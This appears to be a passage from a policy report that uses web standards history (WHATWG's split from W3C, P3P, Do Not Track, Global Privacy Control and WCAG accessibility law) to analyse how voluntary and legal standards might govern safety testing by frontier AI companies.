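Work on XHTML 2 continued alongside HTML until W3C (2009) announced that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of the year and assign more staff to HTML. Steven Pemberton, a leader of the XHTML work, objected that XHTML 2 was not dead. In *XHTML2*, Pemberton (2009) wrote that the companies involved could finish it elsewhere and would no longer have to follow W3C's membership rules. Hickson's group had taken its work outside W3C five years earlier, but that group included browser makers. Pemberton's group had none, and the main browsers never supported XHTML 2.

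The W3C and WHATWG disagreed again over HTML, because the W3C wanted numbered, finished versions and WHATWG preferred a "living standard" that editors revise continually. From about 2012 each published its own HTML, and where the two differed, browser makers tended to follow WHATWG's.

In late 2017 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla gave WHATWG a formal structure. These companies made the four main browser engines, the software that turns code into a page. WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives a steering group of these four the "final say in all matters". To join the group, a company must develop a core browser engine and distribute it widely, and the existing members must agree unanimously. Opera, which had helped to start the revolt, did not qualify because it had switched to Google's engine in 2013. According to WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*, anyone can contribute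 without paying if they make a promise about patents. A standard's editor then judges whether more than one browser maker will support a change. A contributor who disagrees can appeal, and the steering group decides.

In April 2018 the four companies jointly opposed the W3C's plan to approve its own version of the DOM, the standard for how scripts read and change a web page. W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019. W3C promised to stop publishing its own HTML and DOM standards and to consider endorsing snapshots of WHATWG's. It could still raise problems, write tests and refuse to endorse a snapshot. Either side could end the agreement if the other published a rival version.

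The arrangement has lasted. The W3C extended it to further specifications (W3C, 2021), and van Kesteren reported in *Update from the Steering Group* that the W3C had endorsed both HTML and the DOM as Recommendations. According to WHATWG, the four companies still made up the steering group in March 2026.

### Votes and implementers

All W3C members had equal votes, but only those that made browsers could implement the decisions in a working product. When the two groups disagreed about HTML, the members voted for a direction that the key browser makers would not follow. A standards body for frontier AI could easily have the same problem. If three companies build the leading models and 300 universities, charities and customers hold the other votes, the majority can approve a demanding standard and the three companies can leave.

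Leaving was also easy. Hickson's colleagues needed only a mailing list and a website, and they could keep their seats at the W3C, so they gave up almost nothing by working elsewhere. The W3C's better-known name gave them little reason to stay, because users do not choose a browser by who endorsed its version of HTML. An AI body would be harder to leave if something valuable depended on membership, such as access to customers, cheaper insurance or, as with some accessibility guidelines, compliance with a law.

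The WHATWG revolt is a limited precedent for AI companies leaving a standards body. Web authors had good reason to welcome the revolt, because its plan kept their pages working. The browser makers wanted a more practical interoperability standard, which would be useful only if they agreed on it. AI companies that left over a safety test would have no such reason to agree on another one. A body that fears losing them might therefore weaken the test, which would attract much less attention than a public split.

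### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, make the most developed recent case for relying on bodies of this kind in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). The ideal way to govern AI would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but they think no institution can be all of these at once. Democratic safeguards take time, for example, and the people who know most about AI often have a financial interest in it. They therefore argue that private standards should be compared with government regulation as it really works, and on that comparison they call private standards the best "second-best" option.

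Mueller and Yoo argue that companies can drop a poor voluntary standard, whereas a regulator who picks a poor technical rule forces everyone to use it. Wi-Fi, for example, beat Bluetooth as the usual way of connecting devices to a local network because it was faster and reached further, although many people had expected Bluetooth to win. Standards bodies compete as well. Mueller and Yoo point out that Berners-Lee helped to set up the W3C after losing patience with the slow IETF and its "endless philosophical rat holes". They count this as a success for competition between bodies, and WHATWG's founders could give a similar account of their frustration with the W3C.

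Mueller and Yoo also argue that the people building AI would notice changes in the technology sooner than governments would, and that the standards these people write can cross borders more easily than national laws. Governments struggle to hire specialists when new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry. The EU spent more than a year drafting AI Act rules for systems with a single purpose, and had to rework them when ChatGPT arrived. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with far less computing power.

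A standards body can also move too early. In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, designed an elaborate set of networking standards before engineers had learned what worked. Simpler protocols that the IETF had tested in practice became the basis of the internet.

Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, will cost companies money without an immediate benefit. They also accept that AI systems depend much less on global uniformity than the internet does. They rely on the threat of regulation, existing liability law and public backlash to make companies follow the costly standards anyway.

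All of these are outside penalties, so the case for private standards depends on governments and courts more than the word "private" suggests. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this by making the state a "backstop" that watches the industry and may step in. But they cite growing hostility to regulatory agencies in the United States as a reason to prefer a system that costs the government less. That hostility also makes the threat of regulation less believable.

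A believable threat might still not be enough, because regulation usually falls on a whole industry, including companies that behaved well. Suppose the government steps in only if both companies skip testing, and that this lowers each company's payoff from 2 to 0.5. A company will now test if its rival skips, because 1 is better than 0.5, but it will still skip if its rival tests, because 4 is better than 3. Each company therefore prefers that the other be the one to test. To get both to test, the government has to punish only the company that skipped.

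Mueller and Yoo's argument from backlash is weaker still. They imagine AI companies moving to a lenient standards body while civil-society groups and academics stay behind and write a stricter standard, and they expect the public to turn on the companies that left. In the nearest precedent, the browser makers left the W3C's process for WHATWG, and the W3C eventually followed them. This doesn't refute Mueller and Yoo, because WHATWG's rules were not a weaker form of public protection. But it is a reason to doubt that a more inclusive process is enough to preserve the influence of those who stay behind.

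### Cihon on research far from any sale

Cihon also favours standards, and some of his evidence supports Mueller and Yoo. Companies do sometimes accept considerable costs to follow a voluntary conduct standard. ISO 14001 requires an organisation to manage its effects on the environment, and outside auditors check that it does. Certification can cost more than $100,000 for a single site, yet Cihon counted over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Companies wanted the good reputation that a certificate brought, especially among environmental regulators. He adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

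Cihon's main doubt was whether such rewards would extend to basic research. A buyer can refuse a product without a certificate, and a government can write a standard into its purchasing contracts, but customers have much less influence over an experiment that may never lead to a product. Cihon argued that the further an activity is from an ordinary market transaction, the harder it is to get companies to follow a standard for it without outside intervention. He thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers themselves. World trade rules, which push countries towards international standards, would not help much either, because they cover products and related processes.

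This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because companies make some of the important decisions before any sale. They decide how to protect a model from theft during training, and whether to let it run experiments inside the company. A customer who sees only the finished service cannot judge either decision. But Cihon wrote in 2019, when the leading laboratories had few products to sell. They now have many paying customers, so buyers can influence more of their conduct.

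Liability and the threat of regulation can reach research too, as Mueller and Yoo would presumably reply, but only if someone outside the company finds out what happened. Cihon did not think the problem hopeless. He wanted the leading laboratories, then largely absent from formal standards work, to join it, and he hoped standards could spread a culture of safety among researchers.

### Changing the payoffs

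Several outside pressures could give companies a financial reason to test, and liability is the most direct. Mueller and Yoo note that American courts can already hold a careless AI developer responsible for injuries, and that following an accepted standard can count as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. A company that skipped a test all its rivals had performed would have to explain why. But someone must first be harmed and then show that the missing test would have prevented the harm. The tests are mainly meant to prevent the worst accidents, and liability has a limit there because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If an accident would bankrupt it, the possibility of one ten times worse does not increase the penalty it expects.

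Insurance brings part of that penalty forward. Cihon mentions that following standards can lower premiums. If an insurer charged less for tested models, companies that skipped the tests would pay more even before an accident, and the insurer would have a financial reason to check that the tests took place. This works only if companies need insurance, which very rich ones may not, and if insurers can roughly estimate the odds of an accident. They have little experience of serious AI accidents on which to base an estimate.

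Customers can change the structure of the game as well as its payoffs. If enough of them leave an untested model whenever a tested one is available, the payoff from skipping alone might fall from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff from testing alone might rise from 1 to 1.5. A company would then do best to test if its rival tests and to skip if its rival skips. This is much closer to the format game, because an agreement to test would hold once both companies had made it. If the payoff from testing alone rose above 2, a company would test whatever its rival did. Hospitals, banks and governments are the most likely customers to insist on tested models, but they are more likely to pay for protection against their own losses than for a test of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

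Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without any help from customers. Suppose the two companies release one model after another, with a 75% chance after each release that the contest continues. Each company tests until it sees the other skip, then never tests again. If both keep testing, each can expect 12 points in total. A company that skips from the start gets 4 points for the first release and 2 for each later one, for an expected total of 10, so it does better to test. But if it expects its rival to skip from the start, it does better to skip too, because it can expect 8 points that way and only 7 if it tests first. Each company therefore needs some assurance that the other will test, which a standards body could help provide.

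Whether the arrangement lasts depends on how soon rivals notice cheating. With these payoffs, it works if the chance of another round is at least 50% and the rival notices after one release. If the rival needs two releases to notice, the chance has to be at least about 71%, and with three, about 79%. Independent checks that exposed cheating sooner would therefore help even if the checker could not punish anyone. They would have little effect on a company that expects its next model to win the race outright, because it would not expect to need its rivals' cooperation again.

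## Privacy standards that relied on companies' goodwill

The W3C's two main attempts to set norms for online tracking, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) and Do Not Track, both failed. Companies have an incentive not to comply with such norms, because an advertising company that stops tracking people can lose business to rivals that continue. Global Privacy Control, a signal that came from outside the W3C and is technically very similar to Do Not Track, has done better since California required businesses to honour it.

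Most tracking on the web has relied on cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later, for example to remember what is in a shopping basket. An advertising company with material on both a newspaper's site and a clinic's can use its own cookie to recognise the same browser on both. This is called a third-party cookie because the visitor meant to deal only with the newspaper and the clinic.

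### P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) became a W3C Recommendation in 2002. It was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A website would describe its practices in a format that software could read, and the browser would compare them with the user's preferences. The site could also send a summary with each cookie, written in three- or four-letter codes. TEL, for instance, meant that the company might use the data for telemarketing.

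Internet Explorer, then by far the most popular browser, gave sites a strong reason to send these summaries. By default it rejected any third-party cookie that came without one, or with one disclosing that the site collected personal information without offering a choice. But the browser ignored codes it did not recognise, and it did not check whether required codes were missing or contradicted one another. A site could therefore get its cookies accepted by sending nonsense, while a site that described its practices accurately might have its cookies blocked.

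*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how often this happened. Cranor, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, had helped steer P3P's design. Her team used software to check summaries from 33,139 websites for invalid, missing and contradictory codes, and found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Six hosting domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty summaries, and the error rate falls to 24% if each domain is counted only once.

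Some of the errors were obvious slips, such as OPT for OTP. Others are hard to explain as accidents. Amazon's whole summary was the invented code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was the single word HONK. Internet Explorer accepted the cookies of about 98% of the sites with errors.

A summary could also be false in ways that software could not detect. A blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's website recommended a summary that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 of the sites used it. The researchers checked 30 of these sites by hand. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the other policies properly matched the summary's codes. If all 4,360 summaries were false, the share of bad summaries would rise from 34% to 47%.

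Many of these sites' operators probably did not intend to deceive anyone. Internet Explorer sometimes treated part of a company's own page as third-party content and blocked its cookies, which could break the page. Microsoft's support site suggested fixing this by pasting in three codes that did not form a valid summary. Leon and colleagues found that exact text on 2,756 sites. A web administrator could paste it in a minute, whereas an accurate summary would have taken longer and might have got the cookie blocked again.

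Microsoft could have made the browser stricter. Leon and colleagues expected that sites would then correct their errors, though some sites might switch to false statements that software could not detect. Regulators could also have acted. Officials from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a binding statement to consumers, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. By 2010, however, the FTC had not brought a case over a false P3P policy.

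IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) noted that Internet Explorer was the only browser to make meaningful use of P3P. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never adopted it. By 2012 Google's P3P summary was an English sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy. The W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was much simpler. If a user turned on a setting, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, including requests to advertising companies whose material appeared on the page. Microsoft added the setting to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple to Safari a month later, and Google to Chrome in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The W3C formed a working group in September 2011 to standardise the signal and decide what it required of recipients.

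The group soon agreed on most of the format, but not on what "track" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop using a person's browsing history to choose advertisements, but they wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most of it. Under the advertisers' version, someone who turned on Do Not Track would see less relevant advertisements, but the same companies would still record their visits.

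The two sides also disagreed about whom the rule should cover. The definition of tracking in W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) covers data about a person's activity across "multiple distinct contexts", where a context is everything that one party controls. A shop can therefore record everything a visitor does on its own site, but an advertising network that follows the visitor from the shop's site to a newspaper's is tracking. This matches what most people would mean by the word, but it also favours companies that own many popular services over small advertising networks, which can collect data only on other companies' sites.

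The W3C put the signal's format and the duties of those receiving it in separate documents. The first sets no requirements for complying with the user's preference, except for how a site reports whether it complies. The second, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), describes practices to which a site "may claim adherence". The first was mainly an interoperability standard and the second a conduct standard, and a browser could implement the first without any advertiser accepting the second.

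In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would honour the Do Not Track browser signal, but only for users who had actively chosen to send it. On 31 May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track by default.

Most people never change a browser's default settings, so this could have turned an option used by a minority into the norm in a major browser. Advertisers replied that they could not infer a user's wishes from a setting Microsoft had chosen. The W3C group took a similar view, and its text requires general-purpose browsers to leave the signal off until the user chooses. Roy Fielding, one of the text's two editors, wrote a change to Apache, a widely used program for running websites, that discarded the signal if it came from Internet Explorer 10. In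 October the alliance announced that its members could ignore signals set by browser makers.

Advertisers fairly objected that a Do Not Track signal sent by default does not show that the user asked not to be tracked. But a user who has never opened the settings has not agreed to tracking either. The objection also probably mattered less than the advertisers suggested, because the industry still did not start honouring the signal after Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015.

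By then the advertisers had left. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the alliance's proposal for how companies should respond to the signal, because it protected users less than the existing draft, and the alliance withdrew in September. Some privacy advocates had also given up, including Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped develop Do Not Track.

The group kept going for more than five years, and its text became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015. Later it tried to adapt the signal to record people's consent to tracking under European privacy law. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reported that all the major browsers could send the signal, but only Microsoft's had built-in support for the tool that let a site ask for an exception. The group closed on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the standard or planned to. In a message to the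 group's mailing list, Fielding quoted a colleague who said that not enough sites were willing to adopt the standard and that browser makers had stopped working on it.

The W3C's procedure worked properly in this respect, because its implementation requirement stopped it from endorsing a standard that hardly anyone followed. But after years of meetings, the advertisers had no new reason to give up the data.

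### Global Privacy Control

Since 2014, California law had required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal, and many did.

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, went further by giving residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. In August 2020 the state's attorney general adopted a rule requiring businesses to accept a browser signal as a request to stop. Technologists developed such a signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), that October, according to the timeline in *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026). In January 2021 the attorney general confirmed that GPC met the legal requirements. The legal duty therefore came before the signal, which took about two months to develop. A W3C working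 group took up the specification only in 2024.

Like Do Not Track, GPC is a line that the browser adds to its requests, but its scope is narrower. It is an instruction to a business not to sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising based on activity across different sites. The law defines both "sell" and "share", and a sale includes an exchange for something valuable other than money, which covers many arrangements between websites and advertising companies. A shop can still keep its own records of what a visitor does on its site.

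The first public penalty came in August 2022, when Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, agreed to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had sold customers' information without telling them, ignored Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals and failed to fix the problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Advertising companies could see, for example, which prenatal vitamins a customer had put in their basket.

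Other cases followed, including settlements with Disney and the health site Healthline. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, now also enforces the law. In November 2026 Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, agreed to pay $910,986. *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that the company ignored browser signals and that its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker. The joint investigation by California and Minnesota also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.

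The same month, Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that included its failure to process the signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must also test every quarter, on different browsers and devices, whether its opt-outs work. The fine is about 0.02% of the company's annual revenue, so the testing and the publicity may matter more. CalPrivacy went further with Filson, a clothing retailer, and ordered it to stop selling or sharing data from people's devices with advertising technology companies until it could certify compliance.

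Compliance has risen but is still poor. For the most careful measurement, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues visited 11,708 sites with GPC switched on and looked for four kinds of marker that tell advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one such marker, 44% correctly opted the visitor out in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. An earlier study, *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, found 12% in August 2022, but its sites were selected differently, so the true improvement is uncertain. About two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used none of the four markers, and the method cannot show what those sites did.

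The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reported on a later audit whose results look worse. The privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California internet address and concluded that Google continued to track users in 86% of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes. They have a point, because a cookie does not by itself prove that anyone sold or shared the data, but the figures still make general compliance with the law seem unlikely.

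The law also had an unintended effect. A 2023 amendment let businesses drop the opt-out link on their home pages if they honoured browser signals instead. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), a study of the 25,000 most popular sites, found that most sites that removed their links after November 2022 then offered no way to opt out.

### The browsers' turn

California's rule at first applied only to businesses that received the signal, not to browser makers. Brave and Firefox adopted GPC early. According to a letter from CalPrivacy to legislators, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 566* (2025), Google, Microsoft and Apple declined to offer it in Chrome, Edge and Safari, which together had over 90% of the desktop market. All three companies had offered Do Not Track, which had no legal effect. Google and Microsoft sell advertising, so they had an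 obvious reason to prefer a signal that sites could ignore, though this explains Apple's refusal less well.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required browser makers to offer the opt-out signal, mainly because it also covered mobile operating systems. He signed a narrower bill on 8 October 2025. From 1 January 2027, every browser must include an opt-out signal that a reasonable person can easily find and turn on. The law also protects a browser maker from liability if a website ignores the signal (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.136*). The California Chamber of Commerce and advertising groups had opposed the bill, partly because they thought it was unclear how the signal should interact with users' other privacy settings.

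CalPrivacy is now trying to settle some of these questions through new rules. It began the formal process on 4 December 2026, with comments due by 20 January 2027. CalPrivacy (2026) announced that the proposals would name GPC expressly and require businesses to honour a signal before loading trackers that sell or share data. CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would require a business to follow the signal even when it conflicts with a permission the user gave that particular business, though the business could point out the conflict.

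### Was it the law?

Comparing Do Not Track with GPC comes close to a natural experiment. The technology is nearly the same, but only GPC came with a legal duty to obey it, and only GPC achieved substantial compliance. For several years Firefox users could send both signals in the same request, and many companies now state in their privacy policies that they honour GPC but not Do Not Track. The period, the website and the user are the same for both signals, so they can't explain the difference.

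The two signals also differ in what users request through them, which may have affected how companies responded. A request not to sell data is narrower than a request not to track, so it is easier for companies to grant. It is also clearer, which might have helped even a voluntary signal, but that clarity came largely from the law. The W3C group spent years on definitions without persuading advertisers to accept one, and companies that disliked the result could leave. Under California law, companies must comply with the definition of "sale" even while they lobby or go to court to change it.

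The number of users also affects companies' willingness to honour a privacy signal. Do Not Track lost advertisers' support after Microsoft threatened to switch it on for far more people. GPC has not yet faced a comparable increase. It has over 50 million users a month, according to Consumer Reports (2026), one of its founding members, but that is a small share of everyone on the web. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn it on. Even if only a third of them did so once Chrome offered it, honouring the signal would become much more expensive, and companies would have more reason to evade the law or fight it.

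Legal duty still best explains most of the difference, but the law has to require the right conduct and somebody has to enforce it. False P3P codes may well have broken American law against deception, but nobody enforced it. California's Do Not Track rule led websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but did not require them to obey it. European privacy law did not save Do Not Track either, because it also never required websites to obey the signal.

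### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

P3P shows the risk of rewarding companies for what they say about themselves. If governments bought AI models only from companies that declared they had tested them for dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason to publish the declaration, but careful testing would earn them nothing extra unless somebody checked. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than websites, so journalists and researchers can watch each one more closely. But the embarrassment was not enough to stop Amazon and Facebook from posting meaningless P3P codes that anybody could read, even though both companies were already famous.

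The advertisers' 2012 promise also left them a way out, because it applied only to users who had actively chosen the signal. AI companies' commitments can have similar conditions. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a condition is reasonable for a company that fears losing a race, but it also means the company may weaken its commitment just when competition makes that commitment most useful.

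California's experience suggests that it works better for a legislature to create a narrow duty and for technical experts to work out how to meet it. The experts then don't have to persuade companies to act against their own interests, which the W3C could not do. But Global Privacy Control (GPC) is unusually easy to enforce, because an investigator can turn on the signal, visit a website and see which trackers load. Outsiders can't tell as easily whether an AI company skipped a safety test or ignored a bad result, so a similar law for AI would need to give inspectors access to the company's records and models.

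## Accessibility guidelines and how law gives a standard force

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) describe how to build websites that people with disabilities can use. Governments have adopted WCAG more widely than any of the W3C's other conduct standards. It began as a voluntary text in 1999, and governments later made parts of it compulsory, whereas Global Privacy Control began with a legal duty.

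### What the guidelines require

WCAG is based on four principles. People must be able to perceive a page, operate it and understand it, and the page must be robust enough to work with tools such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Each principle has "success criteria", which are statements that are either true or false of a particular page. For example, one criterion is that recorded videos have captions, and another is that visitors can do everything with a keyboard alone.

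Each criterion is assigned to level A, AA or AAA, from most basic to most demanding. Version 2.2 has 31 criteria at A, 24 at AA and 31 at AAA. Laws usually require conformance at AA, which means a page must meet all 55 criteria at A and AA. The W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites because some content cannot meet it.

The rule on colour contrast shows how the W3C made a vague aim testable. The 1999 version called for "sufficient contrast", so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same page. Version 2.0, published in 2008, replaced this with minimum contrast ratios between text and its background, which at level AA are 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text.

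The W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the choice of a 4.5 to 1 contrast ratio. Older standards for screens recommended at least 3 to 1 for people with normal vision. Researchers had found that people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so the W3C multiplied 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5. The same reasoning gives about 7 to 1 for people with 20/80 vision, and the W3C used that figure for level AAA.

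The formula is:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the luminance (relative brightness) of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* defines a colour's luminance as 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B. To find R, G and B, one divides the screen's red, green and blue values by 255 and, except for very dark colours, converts each result c to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

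For grey text on a white page, with red, green and blue all at 118, c is 0.4627, which converts to 0.1812. The three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so the luminance is also 0.1812. White has a luminance of 1, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54, and the text passes. At 119, the ratio is 4.48 and the text fails, though nobody could tell the two greys apart. The W3C does not allow rounding. The boundary is a little arbitrary, but anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

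Other criteria need human judgement. For example, an image that conveys information must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. Software can detect whether an image has alternative text, but not whether that text serves the image's purpose, which depends on the page. A photograph of steps outside a clinic might be decoration on one page and the only warning to a wheelchair user on another.

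WCAG 2.1 added 17 criteria in 2018, many of them for phones and tablets, and version 2.2 added nine more in 2023. W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025) notes that ISO's approval lets more countries adopt the text formally. Work on WCAG 3 began in 2016, and AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) puts the final version in 2028 at the earliest.

### From voluntary text to legal duty

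The US government began with its own purchases. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. The Access Board, a federal agency, wrote the first detailed web rules in 2000, drawing on WCAG 1.0, and in 2017 replaced them with a direct reference to WCAG 2.0. The duty falls on agencies, but it also affects their suppliers, who commonly fill in a form stating how far a product meets each criterion. Suppliers usually make this assessment themselves, so it shares some of P3P's weakness.

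Europe also started with purchasing. Its standards bodies published EN 301 549 in 2014 to help public buyers specify accessible technology, and it now includes WCAG 2.1's A and AA criteria. A 2016 directive then required public bodies to make their websites accessible, and the European Accessibility Act extended similar duties to online shops, banks and other businesses. The Act requires websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are the W3C's four principles, but it does not name WCAG. EN 301 549 supplies the detail, according to a W3C announcement posted by van der Hiel.

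The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids discrimination by state and local governments but does not mention websites. The Justice Department first suggested web rules in 2010, withdrew the plan in 2017, and adopted a rule in April 2024.

| Law | Who must comply | Version of WCAG | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | US federal agencies | 2.0 AA | In force since January 2018 in this form |
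| European Accessibility Act | Many businesses serving consumers | None named; EN 301 549 uses 2.1 AA | In force since 28 June 2025 |
| Justice Department rule | US state and local governments with 50,000 or more people | 2.1 AA | 26 April 2027 |
| Justice Department rule | Smaller governments and special districts | 2.1 AA | 26 April 2028 |

The last two dates are each a year later than planned. The Department of Justice announced the delay on 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) explains that many schools and small governments lacked staff and money, and that generative AI could not yet repair inaccessible pages reliably at scale. It also warns of lawsuits, because individuals can sue under this part of the Act and the Department could not protect governments just by declining to enforce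 the rule. A private right to sue makes it harder for officials to let a rule lapse quietly, though here it also gave them a reason to postpone it.

Another complaint was that a town might become liable without notice, because the W3C text links to explanatory pages that the W3C can change at any time. This seems overstated, since the rule is tied to the June 2018 text and the explanatory pages are guidance that adds no requirements. Still, a town clerk who follows the rule's link finds a banner calling the June 2018 version outdated, which is confusing.

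The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule had already been under consideration for 14 years. The Department of Justice estimated that the delay would save about $2.8 billion over ten years but could not estimate the benefits that disabled people would lose, so the figure can't show that the delay was worthwhile.

### Compliance on a million home pages

Every February WebAIM, an accessibility group in Utah, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites for errors that software can detect. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that the share of pages with at least one WCAG failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, the first increase since 2020. The share was 97.8% in 2019, according to yearly figures collected by the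 web designer Matthias Ott, so it fell by less than two percentage points in seven years.

Most of the errors are basic. Some text had too little contrast on 83.9% of pages, although a designer can check contrast in seconds. About half the pages had an image with no text alternative, and about half had a form field with no label.

The failure rate exaggerates the problem in one way, because a single faint caption is enough to fail a page. WebAIM (2025) found five or fewer errors on 23.4% of pages. But a page that passes may still be unusable, because scanners can't check, for example, whether captions match what a speaker said. Of the images that had a text alternative in 2025, 13.4% had a questionable one, such as a file name or the word "image". Scandiary's *We scanned 40 EU online shops. 34 of 36 had problems* (2026), from a company that sells such scans, estimates that automated checks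 catch about a third of accessibility problems.

WebAIM thinks AI-assisted coding is one likely cause of the setback in 2026. McSaveney adds that coding tools often add many accessibility labels that are wrong or redundant, so a page can pass an automated scan and still be unusable for a blind visitor. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Timeline*, the group writing WCAG 3 decided in May 2026 not to make "automatically testable" a level of conformance, though it may recommend such tests as a first step.

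The group is also trying to make partial progress visible. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* describes a September 2026 draft that would let a site report that it had first dealt with anything that might physically injure a disabled person or unreasonably increase their financial, medical or legal risk. The site would still have to meet every core requirement to conform.

### What the law achieved

Government websites are the best evidence that legal duties help. In the 2025 scan, home pages on .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 71.2 for shopping sites. Federal agencies had been subject to Section 508 for more than two decades by then. But the law doesn't explain the whole gap, because shopping sites' pages have more products and advertising, and WebAIM found that advertising was among the strongest predictors of errors.

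Results among private businesses are poor. More than a year after the European Accessibility Act took effect, Scandiary found at least one accessibility failure at 34 of the 36 European shops it could scan. It chose the shops by hand and had no earlier scan for comparison, so the Act may have improved accessibility, but it hasn't brought general compliance.

In the United States, no federal rule specifies which version of WCAG private businesses must follow, so disabled people sue under the general ban on discrimination. Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counted 160 federal cases that month. In a sample of 92, repeat plaintiffs had brought 97% and a single law firm had filed 34%. Even if every case concerned a different .com site in WebAIM's sample, a year of suits at this rate would reach fewer than one in 200 of those sites. The result of a suit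 is also hard to predict. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, concluded from August's cases that it depends on where the plaintiff files. A business owner may therefore reasonably decide to wait for a complaint before making a site accessible.

Legal backing secured WCAG a place in government purchasing and gave excluded people a way to force changes. It did not get most websites to comply, largely because there are too many sites for regulators and plaintiffs to pursue. Frontier AI has only a few developers to watch, so the greater risk there is that companies would concentrate on whatever an inspector could check most easily.

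### How a standard becomes an obligation

The most direct way to give a standard legal force is to name it in a law or regulation. US federal rules have to name a fixed edition, so the W3C cannot change American law by revising its guidelines. As a result, the law falls behind, and Section 508 still refers to the 2008 edition. This delay would be a bigger problem for AI standards, because a test for dangerous abilities in AI models could be obsolete within a year, whereas colour contrast matters as much now as it did in 2008.

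Public procurement can give a standard force even where the government has no power to regulate the seller. New Zealand's draft accessibility standard applies only to government agencies, but it would require them to demand compliance in all their technology contracts. McSaveney notes that this is how it would reach a software company in Hamilton. The draft uses EN 301 549, a European standard that includes the W3C's criteria, so the company would be following those criteria too.

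The European Union often uses a "presumption of conformity". A law states a general goal, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to work out the details. The resulting text becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way, which is usually slower and riskier.

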